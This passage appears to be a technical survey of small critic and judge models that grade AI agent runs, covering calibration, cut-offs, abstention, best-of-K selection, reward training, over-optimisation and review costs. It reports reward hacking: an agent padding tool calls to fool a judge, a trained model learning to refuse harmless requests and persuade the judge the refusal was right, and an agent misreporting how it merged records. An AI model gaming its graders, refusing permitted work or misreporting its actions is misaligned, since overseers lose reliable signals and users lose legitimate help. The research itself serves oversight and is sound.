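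A decision model, like a prompted judge, has not been trained for one particular grading job, and like a score-only critic, it returns only scores. The first was Jev, from the company TypeSafe. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* that a user sends Jev a text and any number of questions, and it answers each question independently. The version they tested accepts about 32,000 tokens for the text and the longest question together. The average real coding segment in Wang and colleagues' data had 38,000 tokens, so many agent runs would have to be shortened first.

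TypeSafe advertises Jev's probabilities as calibrated. But according to Islam, its launch post uses larger models' predictions as the reference, so Jev could match them and share their mistakes. In *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations* (Kim and Qardahji, 2026), Microsoft warns that the probability from its own 9-billion-parameter model, Decision-1, isn't the chance that the verdict is right. At the default cut-off of 0.75, verdicts were right 51% of the time on the 241 checks with scores within 0.15 of the cut-off, compared with 74% on the rest.

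Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on 37 public datasets, none of which contained agent runs, and found that its calibration depended on the type of question. When it chose from a list of options, its ECE was low, at 0.028. On single yes-or-no questions its probabilities were slightly too low, averaging 0.47 when the answer was yes 52% of the time. When it answered many yes-or-no questions about one text, most of them about rare features, its probabilities were much too high, averaging 0.21 when the answer was yes 4% of the time. A developer who checks every run for two dozen behaviours, as Wang and colleagues' critic does, could also get probabilities that are too high.

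Even the wording of the question can affect calibration. *System One models Are Not Better Rerankers* (Granitzer, 2026) found that the larger decision models were better calibrated than published search-ranking models on one question about relevance, but not on a slightly different one.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared 14 decision models with expert verdicts on 292 agent runs from AgentRewardBench. The published percentages imply that 92 runs succeeded and 200 failed. The table shows five of the models at a cut-off of 0.50, with counts calculated from those percentages.

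| Decision model | AUC | Successes accepted, of 92 | Failures accepted, of 200 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider 1.2 (27 billion parameters) | 0.921 | 65 | 19 | 84% |
| Jev 1.14 (size not public) | 0.895 | 49 | 7 | 83% |
| Kev-4B (4 billion) | 0.887 | 81 | 43 | 82% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 (9 billion) | 0.881 | 44 | 8 | 81% |
| DReX v1.5 (9 billion) | 0.880 | 82 | 57 | 77% |

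At a threshold of 0.50, Jev and Kev-4B make nearly the same number of errors, but 43 of Jev's 50 are good runs it rejects, while 43 of Kev-4B's 54 are bad runs it accepts. The two models rank the runs about equally well, so most of the apparent difference in strictness may come from where 0.50 falls on each model's scale, which a comparison at that threshold alone would not show.

Kev-4B, a small model, ranks runs nearly as well as prompted judges based on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5. Its AUC is 0.887, compared with 0.907 to 0.933 for the judges, and each figure has a standard error of about 0.02. Some of Kev-4B's AUC may reflect differences in task difficulty, as in other tests that pool many tasks. Kev-4B also behaved like Saha's hypothetical critic when asked whether each run had side effects. Its probabilities were all below 0.50, so at the default cut-off it reported no side effects.

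### Choosing a cut-off

If the scores are calibrated, the best cut-off follows from the costs of the two kinds of error. Let F be the cost of accepting a failed run and R the cost of rejecting a successful one. Accepting a run with a success probability of p costs (1 − p) · F on average, and rejecting it costs p · R. Accepting is cheaper when

p > F / (F + R)

If accepting a failure costs 6 dollars and rejecting a success costs 1 dollar, the cut-off is 6/7, or 0.86. With uncalibrated scores, using this cut-off can cost more than rejecting every run. In the example with 1,000 runs, the critic would accept the 400 runs with a score of 0.9. The 80 failures among them would cost 480 dollars, and the 270 successes it rejected would cost 270 dollars, for a total of 750 dollars. Rejecting every run would cost 590 dollars.

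A developer can also skip calibration and choose the cut-off by trying different values on labelled runs. This only requires the critic to rank runs well. On a dataset of unfair contract terms, where Jev ranks clauses very well, Deußer and colleagues raised its F1 from 0.50 to 0.75 by choosing cut-offs on 1,000 other examples. On a dataset of German contract terms, the same procedure gained nothing, because Jev's AUC was only 0.78 and no cut-off could make up for the weaker ranking. A cut-off found this way suits only one weighting of false positives against false negatives, so the developer has to search again if that weighting changes.

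Saha used this approach in October 2026 to test six decision models from TypeSafe, Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI. Each model estimated the chance of failure for each of 100 traces from an apartment-leasing agent. People had already labelled the traces as passing or failing. Typical failures were bookings that didn't go through and conversations that the agent should have handed to a person.

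For an automatic alert, Saha wanted at least 80% precision and 80% recall, with failure as the positive class. Perplexity's Decider, Liquid's d1-ultra and OpenAI's model could reach both at some cut-off, but Jev, Liquid's d1 and Cloudflare's Clef Flash could not. Saha recommends splitting the traces into five parts, choosing a cut-off on four, testing it on the fifth, and repeating this until each part has been used for testing. Tuning the cut-off helped d1 and Clef Flash more than it helped the three models that met the standard.

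With 100 traces, such results are rough. If 30 of them contained a failure, a model that caught 24 would have a measured recall of 80%, but its true recall could be from about 63% to 90%. Each of the five test parts would contain only about six failures. A model that scores just above the 80% line and one that scores just below it may be equally good.

All the traces also came from one agent doing one job. OpenAI's model separated passing from failing traces best, but in the search tests in hev mind's *OpenAI makes four* (2026) it came last of four, behind Jev, Perplexity and Clef. Those tests also show why each model needs its own cut-off. Discarding every document that scored below 0.1 had worked for Jev, but with OpenAI's model, whose probabilities lie closer to 0 and 1, the same rule discarded a quarter of the relevant documents in one collection.

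Choosing a cut-off seems to take more labels than fitting a temperature. Subramanian used small development sets to set how unsure a decision model had to be before a stronger judge took over. One set of 78 items was easier than the rest of its benchmark, so far too few items went to the stronger judge, and accuracy was 17 points below what that judge achieved alone. Subramanian recommends using a few hundred labelled items from the work the model will grade.

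Microsoft reports that Decision-1 caught 78% of failing responses and passed 70% of good ones with the cut-off at 0.75. With the same model and a cut-off of 0.50, it caught 69% of failing responses and passed 79% of good ones. A team that cares mostly about missed failures would prefer 0.75.

### A replay of 220,297 tool calls

Choosing a cut-off is harder when failures are very rare. Southbridge, a company that runs long data-processing jobs with agents, had Jev score 220,297 of its agents' past tool calls for danger (*Models watching models*, Olickel, 2026). More than half were shell commands. At a cut-off of 0.50, Jev flagged 3,814 calls, or 1.7%.

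Olickel also reports that Jev flagged 10 of 18 hazards that the company had reviewed. Those 10 included all three cases of an agent acting outside its assigned scope and both cases of exposed passwords or keys. Seven of the eight misses were labelled "document contract", which apparently means changes to plans or success criteria that the agent should have left alone. With only 18 hazards, Jev's true detection rate could be anywhere from a third to three quarters. These results also don't show how many of the 3,814 flags were justified.

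The published distribution of scores shows what a lower cut-off would have cost.

| Cut-off | Reviewed hazards caught, of 18 | Tool calls flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 3,814 (1.7%) |
| 0.40 | 14 | about 12,000 (5.4%) |
| 0.25 | about 18 | about 61,000 (28%) |

Catching four more hazards would have required about 8,200 more flags. A reviewer would have had to look at more than a quarter of everything the agents did to catch nearly all the hazards. Separate cut-offs for different types of hazard might work better, since Jev's scores for the "document contract" cases were mostly lower than its scores for the others.

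When Southbridge sent calls to Jev again, about 1% of the decisions reversed. That rate is high relative to the 1.7% of calls that Jev had flagged. If it held for all 220,297 calls, a second pass would change about 2,200 decisions. A developer who wants to audit the flags later should save the original scores instead of trying to reproduce them.

Other tests found a similar level of instability. Microsoft repeated 942 checks with Decision-1 and got a different verdict on 17, or 1.8%, compared with 33 for a judge based on GPT-5.5. Subramanian ran 50 comparisons of two answers twice on each of five decision models. Four models made the same choice both times in every comparison, and the fifth did so in 96% of them. But the probabilities from four of the five models changed between runs by up to 0.11, which is enough to reverse a verdict close to the cut-off.

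Clearer questions can make a critic's scores more consistent. Southbridge also asked Jev to rate how complete the task was, from 1 to 100, at 195 points in its agents' work, and sent each request three times. Jev gave the same number all three times in 149 cases, but in the worst case it answered 100, 100 and 1. When Jev instead chose among written descriptions of how far the work had got, the same three requests gave 72, 71 and 69 on the same scale.

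### Abstention

A critic with two cut-offs can accept runs with high scores, reject those with low scores and leave the rest undecided. In the example with 1,000 runs, a single cut-off of 0.50 gives the right verdict on 710 of them, or 71%. If the critic abstains on the 300 runs with a score of 0.6, it is right on 530 of the remaining 700, or 76%. Deußer and colleagues saw larger gains when they kept only the half of Jev's answers with the highest confidence. Accuracy rose from 80% to 96% on bank messages and from 59% to 73% on a dataset with unreliable emotion labels, where more than a quarter of the confident answers were still wrong.

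*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) bases abstention on missing evidence instead of a score. Its verifier inspects the phone or computer after the agent has finished and lists the task's requirements. It counts a requirement as met only if it finds lasting evidence, such as a saved file, and as unmet only if two separate checks contradict it. It does not accept the agent's own claim to have finished as evidence. The run is a success if every mandatory requirement is met and a failure if any is unmet. The verifier abstains in all other cases, and also when repeated inspections reach opposite verdicts.

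Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with a judge that reads the recorded run and with checking programs that a model writes for each task. The programs did better than the judge. The comparison used the same Gemini model for every method and the benchmarks' own automatic checks as the reference.

| Environment | Runs VeriCUA decided | Accuracy on those runs | Accuracy on all runs, abstentions counted as failures | Generated programs, all runs |
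|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 82% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 82.4% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 78% | 88.7% | 79.5% | 75.9% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 70% | 91.6% | 86.4% | 76.9% |

The 95.1% isn't directly comparable with the 82.4%, because the runs that VeriCUA decided were probably easier. A fair test would score the generated programs on the same runs. But VeriCUA is still ahead when its abstentions count as failure verdicts, so skipping hard cases can't fully explain its lead.

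The AndroidWorld percentages are consistent with a set of 148 runs, of which VeriCUA decided 122. In all six of its wrong verdicts, it accepted a failed run. Of the 64 runs it called successful, 58 were, so its approvals were right 90.6% of the time, compared with 95.1% for all its verdicts. These counts also imply that it abstained on 18 failures and 8 successes, so accepting the undecided runs would let in mostly failures, while discarding them would lose some good work.

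VeriCUA depends on a large general model and on access to the machine, so its results are weak evidence of how well a small critic could judge when to abstain. When VeriCUA has only a recording of the run, as most critics do, it does not abstain. If its inspection is inconclusive, it uses a quick first judgement instead, as it did on 23% of the recorded WebArena runs.

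## Using critic scores to select, stop and train agents

Some of a critic's mistakes matter far more than others when its scores are put to use, even though each lowers its accuracy on stored runs by the same small amount. Best-of-K selection lets an agent try a task K times and keeps the attempt with the highest score, so it also favors the failed runs that the critic overrates most.

Suppose an agent tries a task eight times and a critic scores each attempt. The three successful attempts score 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. Four of the five failures score 0.30 or less, but the other scores 0.95. The critic's AUC is 0.80, and with a cut-off of 0.50 it classifies seven of the eight attempts correctly. Best-of-8 selection still returns a failure, because it picks the attempt with the highest score.

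More attempts can make this worse. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time. The critic ranks every success above every failure, except that it places one failure in twenty above everything else. Selection then works only if none of the K attempts is an overrated failure and at least one is a success:

P(chosen run succeeds) = 0.975^K − 0.475^K

| Attempts (K) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
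| Chosen run succeeds | 50% | 73% | 85% | 81% | 67% | 44% |

With a suitable cut-off, this critic would grade 97.5% of stored runs correctly, but using it to choose among 32 attempts gives worse results than making a single attempt.

### Selection and early stopping with the OpenHands critic

Selection only matters on tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail. Wang and colleagues had 148 such tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each with four attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. Their best critic, trained on code survival and behavioural rubrics, picked a successful attempt from the eight on 73.8% of these tasks. A success-only critic, trained without the rubrics, did so on 63.6%, and random choice would have succeeded on 57.9%.

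| Critic | Best of 2 | Best of 4 | Best of 8 | Early stopping, gain over random | Attempts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | 49.2% | 44.2% | 45.6% | +12.9 | 5.12 |
| Real sessions, success only | 65.3% | 68.7% | 63.6% | +19.1 | 1.76 |
| Real sessions, success and rubrics | 66.7% | 72.6% | 73.8% | +17.7 | 1.35 |

The success-only critic did worse with eight attempts than with four. A larger pool may contain more failures that the critic overrates, which would explain the five-point drop, but with 148 tasks it could also be chance. Much of the rubric critic's 15.9-point gain probably came from telling the two Claude models apart. Over all 500 tasks, the gain is 4.7 points, because selection can't change the result on the other 352.

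In early stopping, the agent makes one attempt at a time, and the developer accepts the first one that scores above a cut-off, here 0.50. With the rubric critic, this took 1.35 attempts on average instead of eight, and about 75.6% of the accepted attempts succeeded, slightly more than with best-of-8 selection.

The imaginary critic above also does better when it scores fewer attempts. If a developer accepts the first run that it scores above the ordinary failures, 95% of the accepted runs will be successes, and the developer will need fewer than two attempts on average. Early stopping doesn't search for the highest score, so an overrated failure can do harm only if it comes before a success. This may also explain why the benchmark-only critic gained 12.9 points from early stopping even though it did worse than chance when picking from eight attempts.

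Wang and colleagues credit the rubrics with better-calibrated stopping decisions. But the success-only critic gained slightly more and used slightly more attempts, so the two critics may just be making different trade-offs at the same cut-off. The test also left out tasks that the agent never solved, on which early stopping either accepts a failure or uses all eight attempts.

The critic was much less useful for choosing training data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model on three sets of 3,673 real segments and tested each version on SWE-bench Verified.

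| Training segments | Tasks solved, of 500 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 233 (46.6%) | |
| Random | 231 (46.2%) | −0.4 |
| Highest critic scores | 239 (47.8%) | +1.2 |
| All code survived | 252 (50.4%) | +3.8 |

A gain of six tasks could easily be due to chance. The critic selected the top-scoring 2 or 3% of about 150,000 segments, which is where overrated segments are most likely to be. The survival labels also had an advantage unrelated to accuracy, because every segment with such a label contains committed code, while the critic could give a high score to a segment in which the agent only answered a question.

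### Search critics at Nebius

In *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) at the cloud company Nebius trained a critic to estimate how likely a proposed action was to lead to success. They used it both to guide the agent during a run and to choose among finished runs. The critic was far from small, at 70 billion parameters, but a smaller one could have the same problems.

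To collect the data, they had a 72-billion-parameter model attempt about 6,500 software issues, labelled the runs with tests, fine-tuned the model on some of its successes, and repeated the process. This produced 80,000 successful and failed runs for the critic to learn from. Each run had only a final result, so they needed a target for every earlier step. They used a method called TD(λ), with λ set to 0.7. Leaving out a discount for distant rewards, it is

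target for step t = 0.3 · (critic's estimate for step t+1) + 0.7 · (target for step t+1)

The last step's target is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. Suppose a run succeeded and the critic currently gives the last action 0.6. The target for the action before it is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 1, or 0.88. Using the final result as the target for every step would punish good steps in failed runs. Using only the critic's next estimate would pass its errors back to earlier steps. Mixing the two worked better than using either alone.

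In this setting, the agent runs commands in a software container whose state can't be reliably saved and restored, so it can't try an action and then undo it. Instead, the agent proposes four actions, the critic scores them, and the agent carries out the one with the highest score. The table shows the share of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks solved when the agent could restart after a run that ended without a submission.

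| Use of the critic | Qwen-based agent | GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| Choosing each action | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| Choosing among 5 runs | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Both | 40.0% | 40.0% |

The critic was not trained on any GPT-4o runs, yet it nearly doubled that agent's success rate. The gain from having the critic choose each action stopped growing at eight proposals. Runs that went on to fail also received higher scores when the critic had chosen the actions, which Zainullina and colleagues call value hacking. In a run of 30 steps, the critic can pick an action that it overrates at any step, so its scores can rise without the work getting any better.

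Nebius' *Reasoning critics enable better parallel search for software engineering agents* (2025) describes a similar problem with choosing among whole runs. In an earlier experiment, having more runs to choose from sometimes led to a worse choice. Zainullina and colleagues saw neither a decline nor a plateau in the range they tested, so the decline isn't inevitable. A developer can retrain the critic on the misleading runs that the search finds, but has to repeat the search and retraining several times, which takes a lot of compute.

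Nebius therefore tried a 32-billion-parameter critic that reasons before it gives a verdict. With only a prompt, it approved too many runs. The first attempt at reinforcement learning also failed. Most of the agent runs in the training data were failures, so the critic learned to answer "BAD" every time, regardless of its reasoning. Balancing the data fixed this, and Nebius then tested rewards that penalized false positives.

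| Reward scheme | Success approved | Failure rejected | Failure approved | Success rejected | Approve if chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Precision | 0.8 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 65% |
| More precision | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 80% |

The last column comes from comparing the expected reward for each verdict. Under the strictest scheme, a critic that estimates a 70% chance of success for a run gets a higher expected reward by rejecting it.

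Nebius ranked runs by averaging ten sampled verdicts on each. A strict critic, trained to avoid false positives, was the best at choosing among ten attempts at each of 50 tasks, and the critic trained with balanced rewards was the worst. The prompted critic was lenient and approved too many runs, but it selected about as well as one of the strict critics. The strict critic sometimes gave every attempt a zero when one was good, and the lenient critic sometimes gave high scores to several bad ones. The strict critics were also the best at ranking runs from an unfamiliar agent program, though only slightly with a stronger agent.

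The critic's reasoning couldn't make up for evidence missing from the record. In one run, the agent made an argument of a Django function optional and tested the change successfully, but it never found a second function in another file that needed the same change. The record didn't mention the second function, so the critic confidently approved the patch. Nebius found the same pattern in the other confident mistakes it examined, and suggests running tests on the patch to catch them.

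### Critics as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a critic's scores change the agent, and a critic that selects runs well can still be a bad source of rewards. Shum and colleagues compared two early critics that improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. One supported steady learning, while the other, which had an AUC 0.095 lower and about three times the calibration error, made training collapse. Selection uses only the top score in each group, but training also uses the differences among the other scores.

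The final critic, SWE-RM, worked best when combined with tests. A run that fixed the issue earned 1 plus the critic's score, a finished run that didn't fix it earned just the score, and an unfinished run earned the score minus 0.5. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a failed run could never earn more than a successful one. When eight attempts all failed, the critic could still show which came closest. Tests alone would give all eight the same reward, leaving the agent nothing to learn from.

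The agent trained this way solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained on tests alone. Shum and colleagues also tried each agent on other benchmarks.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and critic | 22.4% | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| Critic only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 31.3% |
| Poorly calibrated critic | 12.0% | 21.0% | 15.0% |

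The critic alone did about as well as tests on these benchmarks, which is encouraging for tasks without tests. On SWE-bench Verified, training with only the critic made faster progress at first but levelled off lower than training with both.

Wang, Gu and colleagues, who built MobileJudgeBench from human-labelled phone runs, also trained copies of one 7-billion-parameter phone agent on AndroidWorld's easy tasks. The reward for each copy came from either AndroidWorld's own rules or one of three prompted judges. The table shows how well each reward source matched human labels and how well the resulting agents did.

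| Reward source | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Easy tasks, best checkpoint | All tasks, best checkpoint | All tasks, final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 94.6% | 98.6% | 87.2% | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 86.9% | 93.6% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 75.6% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 80.2% | 93.6% | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

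The agents rank in the same order as their judges' accuracy, but this is limited evidence that more accurate judges train better agents. The rules also scored the final test, which gave the agent trained on them an advantage. Of the other three judges, two were equally accurate. The one with higher precision produced the better agent at its best checkpoint, as expected if rewarding failed runs does the most harm, but the two agents tied at the end of training. The agent trained with GPT-5-mini also beat the one trained with GPT-5.2, although GPT-5-mini had lower precision. The experiment supports choosing an accurate judge, but it gives little indication of how accurate a small critic needs to be, because all three judges are large models and all the training took place in one environment.

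### Training on written critiques

A critic's explanations can also serve as training data. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a 31-billion-parameter model review the runs of four agents on customer service and online shopping. For each wrong action, the model wrote a critique and a better action. Each agent then learned to produce the critique and the better action when shown its own mistake and a message that the action was wrong. After training, the agents worked normally, without a critic.

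The table averages the published success rates over the eight combinations of agent and benchmark.

| Training on wrong actions | Average success |
|---|---|
| No training | 42.8% |
| Better action, with the mistake removed | 51.2% |
| Better action, after the mistake | 52.5% |
| Critique only, after the mistake | 57.4% |
| Critique and better action, after the mistake | 59.5% |

Agents trained only on critiques of their wrong actions never saw the better actions, but in all eight combinations they outperformed agents trained only on the better actions. The critiques therefore seem to teach something that the better actions don't. Adding critiques gained an average of 8.4 points over the usual method of replacing the mistake, but one agent's 27-point gain on shopping raised that average considerably. The other seven combinations gained 5.6 points on average.

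Zeng and colleagues let the reviewing model see the reference actions and the grading criteria. When they removed this information, the success of three smaller agents on customer service fell by 7.5 points on average, much more than when they simplified the reviewer's instructions. A critic in everyday use has no reference answer, so its critiques would probably be less useful.

An agent has less opportunity to exploit a critic when it learns from written critiques than when it learns from rewards, because the critiques are a fixed set of texts and it can't keep trying new behaviour to see what scores well. Training on critiques can also prepare an agent for reinforcement learning. In one test, an agent trained on critiques before reinforcement learning scored about five points higher on unseen tasks than agents that started from the base model or from imitating the larger model's runs.

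### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the critic's scores but no longer improves the work, or makes it worse. The agent has learned to produce work that the critic wrongly scores highly. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training reinforces any behaviour that earns a high score.

The most detailed study of training with critic scores covers text answers, not agent runs. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to match the scores of a 120-billion-parameter reference model. They then trained other models to write answers that these judges would rate highly.

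When judges answered immediately, larger ones delayed over-optimisation and usually allowed the reference scores to reach a higher peak. But with judges of every size, the reference scores had fallen badly by the end of training, while the judges' own scores were close to the maximum.

Liu and colleagues read the answers of models trained against judges that reasoned first, and found that one model had learned to refuse harmless requests and add text that persuaded the judge the refusal was correct. The trick also fooled the reference model, even after they rewrote its instructions to prevent it. Training against these judges had seemed to work much better because the reference scores kept rising. The model that learned the trick, which has 8 billion parameters, also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a separate creative-writing test graded by GPT-4.1.

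Accuracy on stored answers did not predict any of this. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge and a 14-billion-parameter judge that used rubrics but didn't reason agreed with the reference almost equally well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.893 and 0.897), but training against them had very different results.

Better critics could plausibly solve the problem, because an agent can only exploit mistakes that it can find and repeat. In *Checking the Checkers*, a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain word, and the model's true success rate fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar mistake occurred only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. A critic may therefore not need to be perfect, as long as it makes no consistent mistakes that the agent can find.

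*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) supports this view with an experiment in which an exact checker could measure the true score. It trained a model to write explanations, using various imperfect checkers for the rewards. With a checker that overscored padded explanations, the reported score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With a language model as judge, the true score rose to 0.865, almost the same as the 0.871 from training on the exact score.

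A critic's weaknesses can also be fixed once someone notices them. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for agents, describes training an agent with rewards that depended partly on a language model judge. The agent learned to fill its tool calls with complicated text that made the judge approve failed runs. An extra check on the style of the output stopped this in later experiments. WebRL tries to prevent such problems by training its critic on the agent's current runs, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), which still lists robustness under long training as an open challenge.

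The opposing view is that better critics only delay over-optimisation, because longer training gives a model more time to find the critic's mistakes. Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school maths problems with judges that couldn't see the correct answers. The table shows the results for a model with half a billion parameters, which solved 33% of unseen problems before this training. Wang set each judge's cut-off to accept 80% of correct answers at the start.

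| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted after 100 steps | Problems solved after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% |

The largest judge prevented the decline, but none of the judges detectably improved the accuracy of this model or of one three times its size. Rewarding correct answers did improve the larger model's accuracy, by 5.4 points. A judge's size didn't reliably predict how far the model could fool it, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three model families differed widely.

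The two cases differ partly in how long training ran. The language model judge in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* held up for 150 steps. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the rapid rise in reference scores began only after about 700 to 1,000 steps, so a 150-step test would probably have missed the trick behind it. A critic with no exploitable weakness would solve the problem, but testing a critic on stored runs can't confirm that it has none. The evidence so far suggests that learned critics are more likely to delay exploitation than prevent it. No one has yet published a comparable long test with small critics and agent runs.

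A developer who trains an agent against a critic should therefore also check the work another way throughout training, and stop when the critic's scores rise but the other results do not improve. Unit tests can check code, and people can review a sample of runs where there are no tests. A second language model is a weaker check, since the answers that fooled Liu and colleagues' small judge also fooled their reference model and GPT-4.1.

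## Cost and the division of work between critics and people

The case for overseeing large numbers of agents with small critics rests on four premises:

1. A developer can afford to have a critic check every run.
2. The developer knows how often the critic is wrong.
3. People need to read only the runs that the critic flags.
4. The critic stays accurate as agents improve.

If all four are true, the amount of human work depends on how many runs the critic flags, not how many the agents produce. The evidence is strongest for affordability, at least for runs of ordinary length.

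### The price of a verdict

Wang and colleagues' critic takes about 1.1 seconds to grade a coding segment, compared with 17 for the much larger o3. At those speeds, grading 10,000 segments one after another would take about three hours with the critic and two days with o3. OpenHands considers the critic fast and cheap enough to run while a programmer is still working with the agent.

The *Web-Shepherd* project estimated in 2025 that its critic cost about a tenth as much to run as GPT-4o-mini and a hundredth as much as GPT-4o. The estimate used the critic's measured speed and assumed a processor rented for 1.19 dollars an hour, so a developer whose processor often sat idle would save less. Prices have changed since then. Rao and Li's more recent *Beyond 1M+ Tokens* gives the price of the decision model Jev as 4.2 cents per million tokens. At that price, grading 10,000 coding segments of average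 length (38,000 tokens each) would cost about 16 dollars.

Large judges that inspect a run with tools cost more. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested them on long recordings of desktop work, and the commercial models cost between 9 and 66 cents per recording. The most accurate, GPT-5.5, cost 40 cents, or about 4,000 dollars for 10,000 runs.

A trained critic also has to grade enough runs to justify the cost of training it. For SWE-Critix, 533 hours of reinforcement learning on 128 processors come to about 68,000 processor-hours. At the same 1.19 dollars an hour as for *Web-Shepherd*, this stage would cost about 81,000 dollars, though Hu and Chong used a different kind of processor. That is 8 cents per run if a developer grades a million runs, and 8 dollars per run if they grade 10,000. Below about 200,000 runs, the GPT-5.5 judge would be cheaper even if running the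 trained critic cost nothing. A 4-billion-parameter critic that only outputs scores should be much cheaper to train, since it doesn't have to write eight analyses of every training run.

### The price of human review

People cost far more than any of these models. Pisupati and colleagues' data scientists needed about 20 minutes to check a customer-service run and 30 minutes to check a data-analysis run, even though a judge had already marked the steps to check. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three annotators spent 84 hours finding the decisive mistakes in 184 failed runs, or about 27 minutes per run. The software and search runs in *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) took 30 to 40 minutes each to annotate, and nearly two hours with verification. The *AgentHorizon* recordings, with a median of 121 steps, took 1.7 hours for a first review and another 1.2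 hours for a second.

Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *MAADBench*, assume a wage of 20 dollars an hour and estimate the labor cost at 9.20 dollars for each of the 184 failed runs and 38 dollars for each *TRAIL* run. Engineers who can judge difficult code usually earn more than 20 dollars an hour. Reading 10,000 runs at half an hour each would take one person 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work.

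Long runs also make human answers less consistent. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer science students looked for the step where each long failed run went wrong. Two students who read the same run chose the same step only 40% of the time, and in 38% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. A reviewer may therefore be able to confirm that a flagged run failed but unable to tell the developer what to fix.

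A model can do some of this work. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes hand annotation alone as too expensive for its 1,794 coding runs, which contain more than 63,000 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations and cited evidence for them. Two people then read each complete run, checked the evidence and settled every label, so the draft mostly saved them writing. Their agreement was high, with a κ of 0.78 to 0.94, but both started from the same draft and may have accepted the same mistakes.

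### Runs longer than the critic's window

A cheap critic is of little use if the run doesn't fit in its context window. Both the OpenHands critic and SWE-Critix were trained on at most 64,000 tokens per run, and many agents now produce far more text. Hu and Chong cite LoLBench, a benchmark of large software projects, on which runs average millions of tokens. Rao and Li of Judgment Labs, which sells software for evaluating agents, report that a fifth of the runs on its platform exceed a million tokens. A 64,000-token window holds about 6% of a million-token run.

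Rao and Li give an example of what the other 94% may contain. A user asks an agent to move customer records to a new format and to merge duplicates only when the email addresses match. Partway through, the agent merges 214 records by last name. More than 250 turns later, it reports that it merged them by email. A critic that keeps only the end of the run would see this confident report but not the instruction or the merge.

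*AgentHorizon* shows how much a judge depends on seeing both the instruction and the steps before the final screenshot. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues had people record themselves doing two closely related tasks, such as drawing a logo with a triangle and one with a pentagon. They then created failures by pairing each recording with the other task's instruction. When they removed the instruction, Qwen 3.6 27B judged 98.9% of the recordings successful, whether or not they matched the assigned task. A critic has much the same problem when truncation removes the user's request. Keeping the instruction but showing only the final screenshot gave a balanced accuracy of 49%, no better than chance.

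Dividing a long run into pieces can hide a failure that no single piece shows. Rao and Li had Jev screen each piece for relevance before a larger model judged the pieces it kept. Jev kept 77% of the pieces that contained a failure and 36% of those that didn't. Many failures consisted of two halves, such as a false claim and the tool output that contradicted it, and Jev kept only one half in 42% of these pairs.

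A judge can also search the run for evidence. On runs of 2 million tokens, Rao and Li's searching judge found planted failures with an average F1 of 0.80, for 49 cents per run. Models that read the whole run in pieces reached 0.60 and cost 1.48 dollars. The company that reported these results sells the searching judge and constructed the 100 test runs itself. The *AgentHorizon* results are less favourable to searching. Tools raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy on the harder recordings from 68.6% to 80.9%, but lowered that of Qwen 3.6 27B from 77.6% to 70.4%. A small critic would probably need training in searching as well as judging.

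Finding the mistake in a long run is even harder. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), existing methods located the critical step in 35 to 50% of short runs but in fewer than 15% of long ones. The paper's new method located it in just over 20% of the longest runs.

### The review load for 10,000 runs

Suppose agents produce 10,000 runs, all short enough for the critic to read, and people read only the runs it flags. The critic has roughly the error rates of SWE-Critix, so it catches 64% of failures and wrongly flags 15% of successes. The table shows the result for an agent that fails 20% of the time and one that fails 2%.

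| | 20% of runs fail | 2% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 2,000 | 200 |
| Failures flagged | 1,280 | 128 |
| Successes flagged | 1,200 | 1,470 |
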